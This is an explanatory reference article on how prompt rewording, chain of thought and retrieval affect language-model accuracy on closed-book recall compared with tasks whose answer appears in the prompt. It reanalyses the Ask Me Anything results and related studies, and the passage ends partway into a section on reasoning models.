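# Why better prompts help less on questions that depend on memorised knowledge, and when retrieval is needed

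## What does it mean for a task to rely on memorised knowledge?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it by splitting a very large body of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words) and having the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable.

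A language model learns facts during training because they help it predict text. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) studied T5, a model trained partly by filling gaps in web text. Suppose a training sentence says that Franklin D. Roosevelt was born in January 1882, but the date is missing. The model can fill that gap reliably only if its parameters already encode the date, so training adjusts them to encode it. After some further training on the question-and-answer format, the largest T5, with about 11 billion parameters, correctly answered half of a set of quiz questions without any text to consult. A model's parametric knowledge consists of the facts it can draw on only because training stored them in its parameters.

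Models memorise facts unevenly. Roberts and colleagues point out that nothing in training guarantees that a model learns any particular fact, and that nobody can look a fact up in its parameters as they could in a database. Models recall a fact much better when their training text repeats it often. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) studied small models trained entirely on a public set of about 97 million web documents, and searched those documents for the answers to standard test questions. Their larger models were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than fifty documents as when it appeared in one to five. When the search found no document with the answer, a model with 1.9 billion parameters gave the answer only 0.8% of the time on one set of questions and 1.5% on another.

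A model also has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Its parameters therefore hold little or no information about later events.

A prompt is all the text a trained model receives before it starts to write, which may include an instruction, a question, worked examples or pages of documents. The information in an answer can come from the model's parameters, which the prompt does not change, or from the prompt itself. How much a better prompt helps seems to depend heavily on which of the two holds the answer. *Ask Me Anything* (Arora, Narayan and colleagues, 2022) reported this pattern for the models of its time, with the largest gains where the prompt contained the necessary knowledge and smaller gains on factual recall.

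### What a prompt can do

A prompt can specify the task and the form of the answer. The same request can take many forms, and models are sensitive to which one is used. Arora and colleagues give the example of a short text about John inviting a friend to watch *Jurassic Park* at a theatre. A user can ask the model whether the claim that John went to the park is true or false, or ask where John went. Changing the first question into the second is a reformulation, which rewrites the prompt without adding outside information.

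A prompt can also give the model room for intermediate steps. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so text written before the final answer can serve as scratch paper. This text is called a chain of thought. At first users had to ask for it, for instance by telling the model to work step by step. Developers now train reasoning models to produce it unasked, and this trained version is called thinking. Some models let users turn thinking on and off, and *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) uses this setting to compare the same parameters with and without thinking.

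Finally, a prompt can supply information. The user may paste in a document, or a search system may automatically fetch one from a document store or the web and add it to the prompt. This automatic method is called retrieval.

Changing a prompt adds a fact only if the change supplies information. A clear instruction can stop the model from misreading the task, and a chain of thought may well mention facts that the user never gave, but those facts come from the model's parameters and may be wrong. Some prompts blur this distinction a little. Multiple-choice options include the right answer, so the model only has to pick out a name, which is easier than producing one. A worked example can also reveal more than the format. Still, it is usually easy to check whether the new prompt contains anything about the world that bears on the answer and that the old one lacked.

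### The same band, asked about in different ways

The band Oasis played its first show in 1991 at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. Suppose someone asks a model where the first show took place and includes a paragraph of the band's history that names the club. This is an answer-in-input task. The model has to find the right sentence, avoid confusing the Boardwalk with other venues in the paragraph, and reply in the form the user wants. If it fails, it has misread the paragraph or misunderstood the request, and a clearer prompt has a fair chance of fixing either problem.

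Without the paragraph, the same question becomes a closed-book question, one that the model must answer without any passage, search tool or other source. Roberts and colleagues, who named this kind of test, had in mind a student who must memorise everything before the exam. If the model names the wrong club, there are at least two possible explanations, and the wrong answer looks the same under both: the model may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but be unable to produce it in response to this question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this distinction with the same fact, asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

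The wording of a question therefore does not determine whether it tests memory. Gu and colleagues tested a 2.2-billion-parameter model on questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test built on Wikipedia passages. The answers to all of the questions appeared in the model's training text, but it got only 23% right without the passage, compared with 78% with it. Models a quarter of that size scored about 8% or less even with the passage, so putting the answer in the prompt helps only if the model can extract it.

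Conversely, a model can answer well from a passage while recalling few facts on its own. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on the same text, but for one model in each pair they replaced most names of people, places and organisations with placeholder tags. The masked models did little better than chance on closed-book questions. When the question came with a passage, they matched or beat the ordinary models. On SQuAD, a masked model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 59.8%, against 55.9% for its ordinary counterpart. These are small models, and the researchers trained them further on each test. They also masked the names in the test passages, which may have helped by marking out the candidate answers. Even with these limits, the result suggests that answering from a passage doesn't require much stored knowledge about the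 people and places in it.

The last Oasis question, who is in the band today, is time-sensitive because the correct answer depends on when someone asks it. In 2005 the members were Liam and Noel Gallagher, Gem Archer and Andy Bell. From the split in 2009 until the reunion in 2024, the band had no members. In 2026 the answer is the 2005 line-up plus Paul "Bonehead" Arthurs, a founding member who had left in 1999. A model may have stored all of this accurately and still answer wrongly, if it picks an answer that used to be correct or if the line-up has changed since its training cutoff. It also can't have memorised facts that emerged after the cutoff. Reilly and Richards (2026), in *Oasis confirm huge UK and world 2027 tour, including Knebworth return*, reported on 14 September 2026 that the 2027 tour would open with five nights at Celtic Park in Glasgow. A model whose training text ended that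 summer could have memorised the tour rumours that had circulated all year, but not the confirmed dates.

### Commonsense questions and mixed tasks

Some questions fit none of these descriptions, such as whether a concert will probably go ahead as planned if the singer loses his voice that afternoon. The prompt does not contain the answer, so the model must rely on its parameters, but there is no single fact to recall and no obvious page to retrieve. Many stories, news reports and conversations imply the answer without stating it. Commonsense questions like this draw on what the model learned in training about how things generally go. Gaps in the training text should affect them less than questions about names and dates, because no single document matters much.

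Common sense can also help answer questions that look like pure recall. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested models on facts about people, places and works, and found that some types of question were easy to guess. A model can often guess a person's nationality from their name, and can do fairly well on questions about the colour of something by answering "red". A correct closed-book answer is therefore weaker evidence that the model has memorised the fact when there are few plausible answers.

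Most real tasks rely partly on memorised knowledge and partly on information in the prompt. If someone asks how many years passed between the first Oasis show and the band's 1996 concerts at Knebworth, the prompt gives one date, and the model has to recall the other and subtract. A programmer who pastes in broken code needs the model to read the code and remember how the software library behind it behaves. Even tests that seem to measure only reading depend partly on memory. With the SQuAD passage in the prompt, the 2.2-billion-parameter model that Gu and colleagues tested got 78% of questions right when its training text had also contained the answer and 74% when it had not. This gap is small compared with the effect of including the passage, but it appeared in nearly all of their models.

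### The datasets that recur

Researchers study these questions with a small number of public test sets:

- **Natural Questions:** real queries to Google's search engine, each with a Wikipedia article that contains the answer.
- **TriviaQA:** 95,000 question-and-answer pairs by trivia enthusiasts, which Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, issued together with about six evidence documents per question.
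- **WebQuestions:** web queries with answers from Freebase, a database of facts.
- **PopQA:** about 14,000 template questions on 16 types of relationship, such as who directed a film, with a measure of how popular each subject is.
- **SimpleQA:** 4,326 short questions with a single answer that does not change over time, from Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*.
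- **DROP:** 96,000 questions about paragraphs, in which Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DROP*, require the model to add, count or sort what it reads.

Natural Questions and TriviaQA can be used as open-book or closed-book tests. Both came with documents, which Roberts and colleagues removed to make the closed-book versions. A TriviaQA score therefore means little unless we know what was in the model's prompt. DROP always supplies the paragraph, so memory hardly matters. Intermediate steps can still matter, because finding the right sentence is not enough to answer the question.

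PopQA is a question set for studying long-tail facts, which appear rarely in training text. Counting how often a fact appears takes a lot of computation, and is impossible when a developer keeps the text secret, so *When Not to Trust Language Models* used monthly Wikipedia page views as a proxy. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model when the paper appeared, answered about 35% of all PopQA questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects.

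SimpleQA is deliberately hard: it includes only questions for which at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong. A low score therefore does not imply that a model gets most everyday facts wrong. Every question also had to be answerable as of 31 December 2023, so that models with different knowledge cutoffs could be compared fairly. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) later removed duplicates and faulty labels to produce a version with 1,000 questions.

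### Counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals

A model can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain (decline to answer). Accuracy is the share of all questions that it answers correctly. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) defines the hallucination rate as the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly.

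Accuracy alone can mislead because it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined questions. When Wei and colleagues ran SimpleQA on 2024 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 38% right and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29%. But GPT-4o attempted nearly every question and got 61% wrong, while Claude declined 35% and got 36% wrong. Among the questions each model attempted, Claude was right more often.

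A prompt can change how willing a model is to guess without changing what it can recall. Zhao and colleagues told most of their models to answer only when sure, but had to drop that instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because it led them to decline more than 80% of the questions. If a new prompt raises accuracy on closed-book questions, the model may just be guessing more often, and a higher hallucination rate would be a sign of this.

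Automatic grading also adds some noise. Roberts and colleagues read 150 of T5's answers on Natural Questions that their software had marked wrong, and found that only 62% were real errors. Some of the others differed from the official answer only in phrasing, and some were correct but missing from the official list. The remaining 17 questions could not be judged without knowing the date or article the questioner had in mind. For example, one asked for the secretary of state for Northern Ireland, and T5 and the answer key named different politicians who had both held the post.

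A model that answers a question wrong once might get it right on another try, because it normally picks each token partly at random. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 10%, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one correct answer. Plugging a measured success rate into this formula gives estimates that are too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) instead draws a larger pool of n answers and computes the chance that k answers picked at random from that pool include a correct one.

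When pass@k is well above single-attempt accuracy, the model can produce correct answers that it does not usually give. This could be due to stored knowledge or luck. A model that guesses the month of an event at random has about an 82% chance of being right at least once in twenty attempts. Gekhman and colleagues sampled up to 100 answers per question, and for their template questions they chose only relationships with many possible answers, which makes lucky correct answers much rarer.

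## What did the original experiments on reformulated prompts find?

In 2022 most openly available language models had learned only to continue text, not to follow instructions, and a small change in a prompt could change their accuracy a lot. Users usually responded by looking for one very good prompt per task. Arora and colleagues instead asked the model the same question in several reasonable ways and combined the answers. They called the method Ask Me Anything and presented it in 2023 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Their most detailed results come from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI.

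### How the method works

Recall the text in which John invites a friend to watch *Jurassic Park* at a theatre, and the claim that John went to the park. A standard prompt of the time gave the model both and told it to output "True" or "False". Ask Me Anything reaches the same label in stages:

1. A question prompt shows the model a few claims rewritten as questions ("the balloon popped" becomes "Did the balloon pop?") and then gives it the new claim. The model writes "Did John go to the park?"
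2. An answer prompt shows it a few passages with questions and answers, followed by the text about John and the question it has just written. The model answers "No".
3. That answer counts as a vote for one of the task's labels, here "False". If the labels are unusual, the model also does the matching. On DBPedia, a test with 14 categories, it might first describe a text as being about a "journal" and then pick "written work".
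4. The model repeats these steps with other pairs of prompts, called prompt chains, which use different worked examples or a different style of question, such as "Where did John go?" Each task has three to six chains.
5. A statistical procedure combines the votes.

The simplest way to combine the chains' answers is a majority vote, which works best when the chains are about equally reliable and make unrelated mistakes. Arora and colleagues found that neither condition held. When they compared sets of five prompts, the best beat the worst by about ten points. The prompts also tended to fail on the same inputs. Of the inputs that at least one of two prompts got wrong, both got about 40% wrong. If the two prompts made unrelated mistakes and were each right 60% of the time, the figure would be 25%.

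They therefore used weak supervision, a family of methods, to estimate how accurate each chain is without knowing any correct answers. Suppose three chains answer yes-or-no questions, each is right more than half the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Two chains with accuracies a and b will agree on a fraction ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the inputs. If chains A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 66%, and B and C 62%, the only accuracies that fit are 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C. The full procedure also estimates which chains share mistakes. It then chooses the label y with the highest probability given all the votes, Pr(y | votes).

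On RTE, a test of whether one text implies another, GPT-J's five chains averaged about 61%, a majority vote scored 66%, and weak supervision scored 75%. For tasks with free-form answers, the researchers used a majority vote instead of weak supervision. Voting added nothing on the closed-book tasks, so any improvement there came from the prompts.

Rewording also mattered more than voting on CommitmentBank, another test of whether a text supports a claim. When Arora and colleagues used weak supervision to combine votes from three ordinary prompts, GPT-J scored 50.0%, compared with 83.9% when the votes came from reworded prompts.

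### Why open questions suited these models

EleutherAI trained GPT-J on the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books and other writing. Arora and colleagues searched a 2% sample of it for wording used in prompts. Phrases that restrict the answer, such as "true or false?" and "yes or no?", appeared 222 times. Questions with words like "Is" or "Did" appeared about 378,000 times, and questions with words like "Who" or "Where" about 640,000 times. GPT-J's training data therefore contained far more ordinary questions than phrases that restrict the answer.

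This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because "true or false?" is a fixed phrase, while the pattern for "Who" matches any question containing that word. The comparison also shows only a correlation, since nobody trained a second model on text with the questions removed. The explanation is still plausible, and it concerns how well the model interprets the request, not which facts it has memorised.

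### The scores

Arora and colleagues compared their method with a few-shot prompt containing three worked examples in the older format. They ran the same 20 tests on GPT-J and BLOOM, another open model, with 7.1 billion parameters. The scores below are percentages, and the gains are in percentage points. The division into three groups is this reference's own.

| Task | What the model must do | GPT-J, few-shot | GPT-J, Ask Me Anything | GPT-J gain | BLOOM gain |
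|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer in the input** | | | | | |
| CommitmentBank | Judge a claim against a text | 25.0 | 83.9 | +58.9 | +36.5 |
| WSC | Say what a pronoun refers to | 36.5 | 77.9 | +41.4 | +0.9 |
| DBPedia | Sort texts into 14 categories | 50.7 | 83.9 | +33.2 | −1.8 |
| SST-2 | Say if a film review is positive | 64.9 | 95.7 | +30.8 | +34.6 |
| DROP | Reason over a paragraph | 32.3 | 51.6 | +19.3 | +37.4 |
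| RTE | Judge a claim against a text | 58.8 | 75.1 | +16.3 | +14.4 |
| AGNews | Sort news by topic | 74.5 | 86.4 | +11.9 | +13.4 |
| WiC | Compare a word's sense in two sentences | 53.3 | 61.0 | +7.7 | +10.1 |
| ANLI, round 3 | Judge a claim, with tricky cases | 33.8 | 40.9 | +7.1 | +4.8 |
| Amazon | Sort products into 9 classes | 62.5 | 68.2 | +5.7 | +13.3 |
| ANLI, round 1 | As round 3 | 32.3 | 37.8 | +5.5 | −3.4 |
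| ANLI, round 2 | As round 3 | 33.5 | 37.9 | +4.4 | +1.5 |
| MultiRC | Check answers against a passage | 60.8 | 63.8 | +3.0 | +38.4 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no from a passage | 66.5 | 67.2 | +0.7 | +20.9 |
| ReCoRD | Complete a news passage | 75.6 | 74.4 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| **Commonsense** | | | | | |
| StoryCloze | Choose the ending of a story | 51.0 | 87.8 | +36.8 | +32.3 |
| COPA | Choose a likely cause or effect | 77.0 | 84.0 | +7.0 | +9.0 |
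| **Closed-book or time-sensitive** | | | | | |
| WebQuestions | Recall a fact | 29.1 | 44.1 | +15.0 | +7.9 |
| Natural Questions | Recall a fact | 13.7 | 19.6 | +5.9 | +3.0 |
| RealTimeQA | Answer questions about recent news | 34.7 | 36.0 | +1.3 | +7.2 |

Arora and colleagues concluded from these scores that the method helps less when a task relies on memorised knowledge, in which they included common sense. They added that information retrieval "may help close the gap" when the model lacks the knowledge, for instance by letting it query a database or search engine.

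With the new prompts, GPT-J also beat the published scores of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 15 of the 20 tests. GPT-3 had the older prompts, though with more worked examples on most tests, so this does not show how the two models compare when both get good prompts. Of the five tests on which GPT-3 stayed ahead, only Natural Questions is closed-book, and three of the others supply a passage.

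### Regrouping the table

The group averages, also calculated for this reference, only partly support the researchers' interpretation. GPT-J gained an average of 16.3 points across the 15 tasks whose input contains the answer and 7.4 points across the three closed-book or time-sensitive tasks. But the median gain in the first group was 7.7 points, so a typical task in that group improved about as much as the average task in the second. A few very large gains account for most of the difference between the averages.

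The results on commonsense tasks don't fit the original interpretation well. The two commonsense tasks gained 21.9 points on average, more than the tasks whose answers were in the input. If they are counted as memory tasks, as the researchers' wording suggests, the average gain for that group rises to 13.2 points.

BLOOM's results fit the claim better. Its answer-in-input tasks gained an average of 14.6 points (median 13.3), compared with an average of 6.0 for the closed-book and time-sensitive tasks. But which of these answer-in-input tasks improved differed sharply between the two models. MultiRC gained 3 points with GPT-J and 38 with BLOOM, while DBPedia gained 33 with GPT-J and fell slightly with BLOOM. Having the answer in the input can't explain this difference, because it was there for both models.

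RealTimeQA also doesn't belong with the closed-book tests. Arora and colleagues adapted the prompt from *RealTime QA* (2022), which gave GPT-3 newly retrieved documents, and their own prompts include five retrieved articles with each question. In one printed example, the question is which continent will soon require a common phone charger, and the first article mentions European regulators. The gain of 1.3 points is therefore weak evidence about recall, and on a test of 187 questions it amounts to two or three answers. Moving RealTimeQA to the first group leaves two closed-book tasks with an average gain of about 10.5 points, compared with 15.4 for the first group.

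### When a gain is really a repair

Many of the largest gains started from scores that were no better than guessing. CommitmentBank has three labels, so random guessing would score about 33%, but GPT-J scored 25% with the old prompt. The model evidently wasn't doing the task, so a prompt that got it to do the task was bound to raise its score a lot. This test has only 56 questions, so the biggest gain in the table comes from 33 extra correct answers.

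In a separate comparison, Arora and colleagues tried calibration, which measures how strongly the model favours each label regardless of the input and corrects for it. Calibration alone raised the CommitmentBank score from 22.0% to 58.9%, while a free-form question raised it to 83.3%. Correcting the model's preference among the labels could therefore have delivered about 60% of the improvement without any rewording.

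The WSC scores are odder still. The old prompt asked, for instance, whether "his" referred to Mark, and the model had to say yes or no. GPT-J's 36.5% is exactly what it would have scored by saying yes every time. BLOOM's old score, 63.5%, is exactly what it would have scored by always saying no. That would explain why rewording appeared to help one model by 41 points and the other by less than one. If GPT-J had been stuck on "no" instead, its gain would have been 14 points. (Its apparent preference for "yes" is also awkward for a suggestion by Arora and colleagues that word frequencies in the training text bias such answers: "no" was about 36 times as common as "yes" in their sample.)

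GPT-3's developers had not always used the older format. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, already used a WSC prompt with an explicit question about what the pronoun referred to. For StoryCloze, it supplied the story and compared two possible endings. With that plainer format and no worked examples, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters scored 77.7%. GPT-J is about the same size but scored only 51.0% with the older format, close to the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that this prompt didn't work either. Most of the 37-point gain on StoryCloze therefore probably came from fixing the prompt, and is little evidence about the model's common sense.

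For SST-2, Arora and colleagues print an old prompt and a new one with the same instruction but different worked examples. The old prompt has two negative reviews and one positive, while the new one has two of each. GPT-J still gained 31 points. By contrast, BoolQ and MultiRC were already in question form, so there was little to reformulate, and GPT-J barely improved on either.

Without CommitmentBank and WSC, the two tests on which GPT-J began well below chance, the average gain on answer-in-input tasks falls from 16.3 points to 11.1. The gap between these tasks and the memory tasks shrinks by more than half. With so few memory tasks, the remaining gap could easily be due to which tests the researchers happened to choose.

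Later work suggests that strict scoring can also make prompts look more important than they are. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven newer models with 12 paraphrased prompt templates per task. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, when software scored the options by their probability, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across templates. When another language model judged the written answers by their meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point. Scoring remains a problem with current models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that on one cybersecurity test Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by option probabilities and 45.7% by its written answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by option probabilities and 85.9% by its written answers.

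Hua and colleagues also had people check a sample of answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 for 88% of the closed-book SimpleQA questions, compared with 66% for NarrativeQA, which asks about a supplied story. This gap is limited evidence that wording matters less for recall, because a model can be consistent on hard questions by always getting them wrong. A measure of agreement that corrects for chance puts the two tests much closer together, at 0.79 and 0.73. The templates were also only paraphrases, a much milder change than turning a claim into a question.

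### Points, percentages and errors removed

The comparison so far has used percentage points. In relative terms, the typical memory task benefited more from rewording than the typical reading task, which is the opposite of the usual summary. GPT-J's score on Natural Questions rose by only 5.9 points, but it started at 13.7%, so the model gave 43% more correct answers. On WebQuestions it gave 52% more. The median relative gain for tasks that included the answer in the input was 17%.

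Another measure is the share of the model's errors that the new prompt removed. The net reduction was 7% on Natural Questions and 21% on WebQuestions, compared with a median of 16% for the answer-in-input tasks. This seems the most useful measure for someone deciding whether to rephrase a question their model has just answered wrongly. The Natural Questions result supports the original reading, but the WebQuestions result goes against it.

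Relative gains are large on Natural Questions mainly because the model knew few of the answers to begin with. Even after the improvement, it got four out of five questions wrong. The improvement can be accurately described as a 43% increase or a 5.9-point one, so anyone who claims that prompts "help less" with recall needs to specify the measure.

### What GPT-J still got wrong

Arora and colleagues examined the remaining errors and traced some to missing knowledge. One Natural Questions item asks for the name of the dog in *Tom and Jerry*. GPT-J answered "Fido", but the dog is called Spike. The model had interpreted the question correctly and given a plausible name for a dog.

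Their other example comes from BoolQ, which always supplies a passage. The passage describes a Philadelphia roll as sushi made with smoked salmon, and the question is whether the salmon is cooked. GPT-J answered no. The official answer is yes, and the researchers attributed the error to the model not recognising that smoked food is cooked. That answer is debatable, since cold smoking doesn't heat fish enough to cook it, but either way the passage alone doesn't settle the question. Some tasks in the answer-in-input group therefore also need outside knowledge. Amazon's product classes are another example, as models of every size scored close to zero on the class "Amazon Instant Video".

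Other errors were unrelated to missing facts. GPT-J correctly described a car as an "automobile" but then gave that as its category instead of choosing "mean of transportation" from the list in the prompt. It also struggled to turn long sentences into questions and to find answers in long passages. One printed example of an error on a long passage looks like a labelling mistake. Asked which team scored first in an American football game, GPT-J said the Patriots, who kick a field goal in the passage to lead 3–0, but the official answer is the Dolphins.

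The WebQuestions results are the study's best evidence that prompting can improve recall. The first prompt got GPT-J to write a sentence of background, and the second had it answer the question with that sentence as context. Asked who was governor of Ohio in 2011, GPT-J first wrote that John Kasich was the current governor and then gave his name. No outside information about Ohio had entered the prompt, so the fact must have come from the model's parameters. The old prompt doesn't seem to have been faulty either, since GPT-J scored 29.1% with it, slightly above the 27.7% that the similar-sized GPT-3 model scored with 64 worked examples.

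Arora and colleagues used the same approach for Natural Questions and gained much less than on WebQuestions. They suggest that WebQuestions contains simple questions whose answers the model probably saw in training. The background sentences could also be unreliable. For a question about the main mineral in lithium batteries, GPT-J falsely wrote that lithium was the most common element in the periodic table, though this still led to the right answer. Writing background first was an early form of a technique that other researchers later developed.

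### Larger models and instruction-trained models

Arora and colleagues also grouped GPT-3's published scores by the kind of knowledge each task needed, to see where a larger model helped most, and reported that the trends agreed with their own findings. Between the models with 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, accuracy on two tests of recall rose from 17.0% to 29.9% (Natural Questions) and from 51.6% to 71.2% (TriviaQA). On StoryCloze it rose only from 81.2% to 87.7%, although there was less room for improvement. This pattern would be expected if recall depends on storage, because a larger model can store more facts.

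The same scores also show that prompts can matter a good deal for closed-book questions. With no worked examples in the prompt, the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 answered 5.8% of Natural Questions correctly. One example raised this to 9.8%, and 64 raised it to 17.0%. The examples were questions about other subjects, so they mostly taught the model what sort of answer to give. Going from no examples to 64 added nearly as many points as making the model 26 times bigger.

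Arora and colleagues report an average gain of 10.2 points across all their models, but this figure doesn't measure the effect on recall, because the seven tests behind it include no closed-book questions. Three families of ordinary text-continuing models gained 11 to 12 points on average, while T0, a 3-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained further on a wide range of tasks written as prompts, gained only 2.9.

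The researchers suspected that this extra training had made T0 worse at learning from examples in the prompt, and T0 did poorly when they tested its ability to write questions. It may also have had less to gain because it had already been trained on restrictive prompts. When they combined T0's answers to ten prompts of the kind it had been trained on, it scored 69.7% on RTE, compared with 59.2% with Ask Me Anything. On CommitmentBank the figures were 60.7% and 50.0%. The most effective wording seems to have depended on each model's training, and open questions had the biggest advantage with models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

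## Does the pattern hold for other prompting methods and newer models?

Ask Me Anything is one way of rewording prompts, and its task-by-task results come from two small models without instruction training. Researchers have tested chain of thought far more widely. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched the papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing for experiments that compared a chain-of-thought prompt with a request for the answer alone. They found 1,218 such comparisons in 110 papers.

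In these papers, chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or following a coin through a series of flips), 12.3 points on maths and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, it raised average accuracy only from 56.1% to 56.8%. CommitmentBank, which had also shown the largest gain in Ask Me Anything, was one of the few exceptions.

### Looking things up and working things out

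The meta-analysis can't show whether recall gains less than reading, because its categories mix the two. One category puts closed-book questions together with reading comprehension, and the "encyclopedic knowledge" category consists mostly of open-book tests. The experiments that Sprague and colleagues ran themselves are more useful here. They tried 20 datasets on 14 models, from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Averaging their scores over the 14 models gives these results:

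| Test | What the model must do | Accuracy, direct answer (%) | Change with chain of thought (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT reading comprehension | Answer from a passage | 73.5 | −0.4 |
| MuSiQue | Combine facts from several passages | 63.5 | −1.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Solve puzzles of logic and language | 50.3 | +15.3 |
| Maths, four tests | Mostly solve word problems and equations | 22.6 | +27.6 |
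| CommonsenseQA | Answer everyday questions | 79.2 | −1.3 |
| PIQA | Choose a practical method | 86.4 | +0.1 |
| StrategyQA | Recall facts and combine them | 68.7 | +4.3 |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in many subjects | 71.6 | +3.2 |

The first three tests in the table all put the necessary information in the prompt, but scores improved only on the puzzles. Chain of thought therefore seems to help when the answer has to be worked out, regardless of where the information is. The same split appears among tasks based on a story or passage. On short murder mysteries, where the model must weigh each suspect's motive, means and opportunity, chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score from 70.8% to 87.6%.

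Writing out the steps helped a little on closed-book questions, mostly those that involved calculation. As much as 95% of the improvement on MMLU came from questions with an equals sign in either the question or the model's reply. In a physics question of this kind, the model also has to recall the formula, but writing out the steps mainly helps with the calculation that follows.

Another experiment supports this explanation. Sprague and colleagues had models turn maths problems into short computer programs, and compared three ways of getting the answer from the program. Giving the answer straight after writing the program recovered only part of the benefit of chain of thought. Models did better when they worked through the program step by step, and usually better still when ordinary software ran it. Most of the benefit came from carrying out the steps and keeping track of intermediate results.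 Recalling who directed a film or finding a name in a paragraph involves no such steps.

StrategyQA is in between. The title of the paper that introduced it asks whether Aristotle used a laptop. To answer, a model must recall roughly when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared, then compare the dates. StrategyQA's designers built it to reward breaking a question into parts, so the 4.3-point gain isn't surprising.

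These results agree with the 2022 claim that prompting does little for recall, but not with the claim that it does much more when the answer is in the input. The evidence on recall is limited because the knowledge tests were all multiple-choice, so a model only had to recognise the right option. None of the 20 datasets was an open-ended test of single facts like Natural Questions or SimpleQA.

### Commonsense questions

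One CommonsenseQA question asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day, and the model picks from five options (a waterfall would work). PIQA describes a physical goal and asks which of two methods would achieve it. Other tests cover social situations or have the model fill in a number missing from a sentence, such as how many wings penguins have.

Researchers group commonsense tests with memory tasks because the questions come without a passage. But answering them also takes some inference from general facts, and the results don't consistently match those of the memory tasks. Ask Me Anything raised scores more on commonsense tests than on reading tests, while chain of thought barely raised commonsense scores.

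A different kind of prompt works by getting a model to state the relevant general facts first. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, did this in two steps:

1. They showed GPT-3 five questions, each with a useful piece of background, and had it write up to 20 background statements for a new question. The examples deliberately avoided giving the answer. For the penguin question, the background was that birds have two wings and that a penguin is a kind of bird.
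2. A second model, usually a version of T5, read the question with each statement in turn, and once without any. It chose the option that received the highest probability in any of these readings. In symbols, it picked the answer a that maximises p(a | kₘ, q) over all the statements kₘ, where q is the question.

One test item is the statement that part of golf is trying to get a higher point total than others. A T5-based model labelled it true, but labelled it false when its input also included the generated statement that the player with the lowest score wins.

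Without further training on the tests, T5 improved from 64.1% to 72.5% on the missing-number test, from 39.9% to 47.3% on CommonsenseQA, and from 44.9% to 55.0% on a school science test. The method helped less when developers had already trained the answering model on such questions. One such model improved only from 85.2% to 85.3% on CommonsenseQA.

GPT-3 wrote these statements, so they gave T5 outside information, and T5's gains are poor evidence that it already had knowledge it wasn't using. On the development questions of the missing-number test, GPT-3 scored 60.5% when it answered directly and T5 scored 67.5% alone, but T5 scored 78.0% with GPT-3's statements. GPT-3 evidently had useful knowledge that it didn't apply when answering directly.

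Liu and colleagues also compared generated statements with retrieved ones, and the result depended on the source available for retrieval. Sentences from Wikipedia and a collection of general statements raised scores on the missing-number test by only about one point. Google results did slightly better than generated statements on a test of yes-or-no claims. On the science test, supplying the facts used to write the questions beat generated statements by more than 18 points.

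A likely reason for the poor result with Wikipedia is that people seldom write down what every reader knows. Encyclopedia writers have little reason to mention that a penguin has two wings, and an article that mentions a penguin's wings is probably about how it swims. This reporting bias should affect a language model less than a search engine, because the model can generalise from many indirect hints, while the search engine has to find a sentence that states the fact. Search engines also tend to rank pages by how closely they resemble the question. *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (2024) points out that pages that are "relevant" in this sense often don't help with reasoning.

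Better documents can partly solve the problem. *Retrieval Augmentation for Commonsense Reasoning* (2022) describes a purpose-built collection of more than 20 million commonsense documents and a search system trained to use it. Together they set new records on two commonsense tests. Retrieval can therefore help with common sense, but the kind of text that ordinary sources leave out may have to be collected first.

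### Models that already reason

Most of the models above reasoned in writing only when a prompt led them to. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) compared eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice tests, using the same questions and scoring rules throughout. The tests cover subjects such as medicine, physics and industrial sensors.

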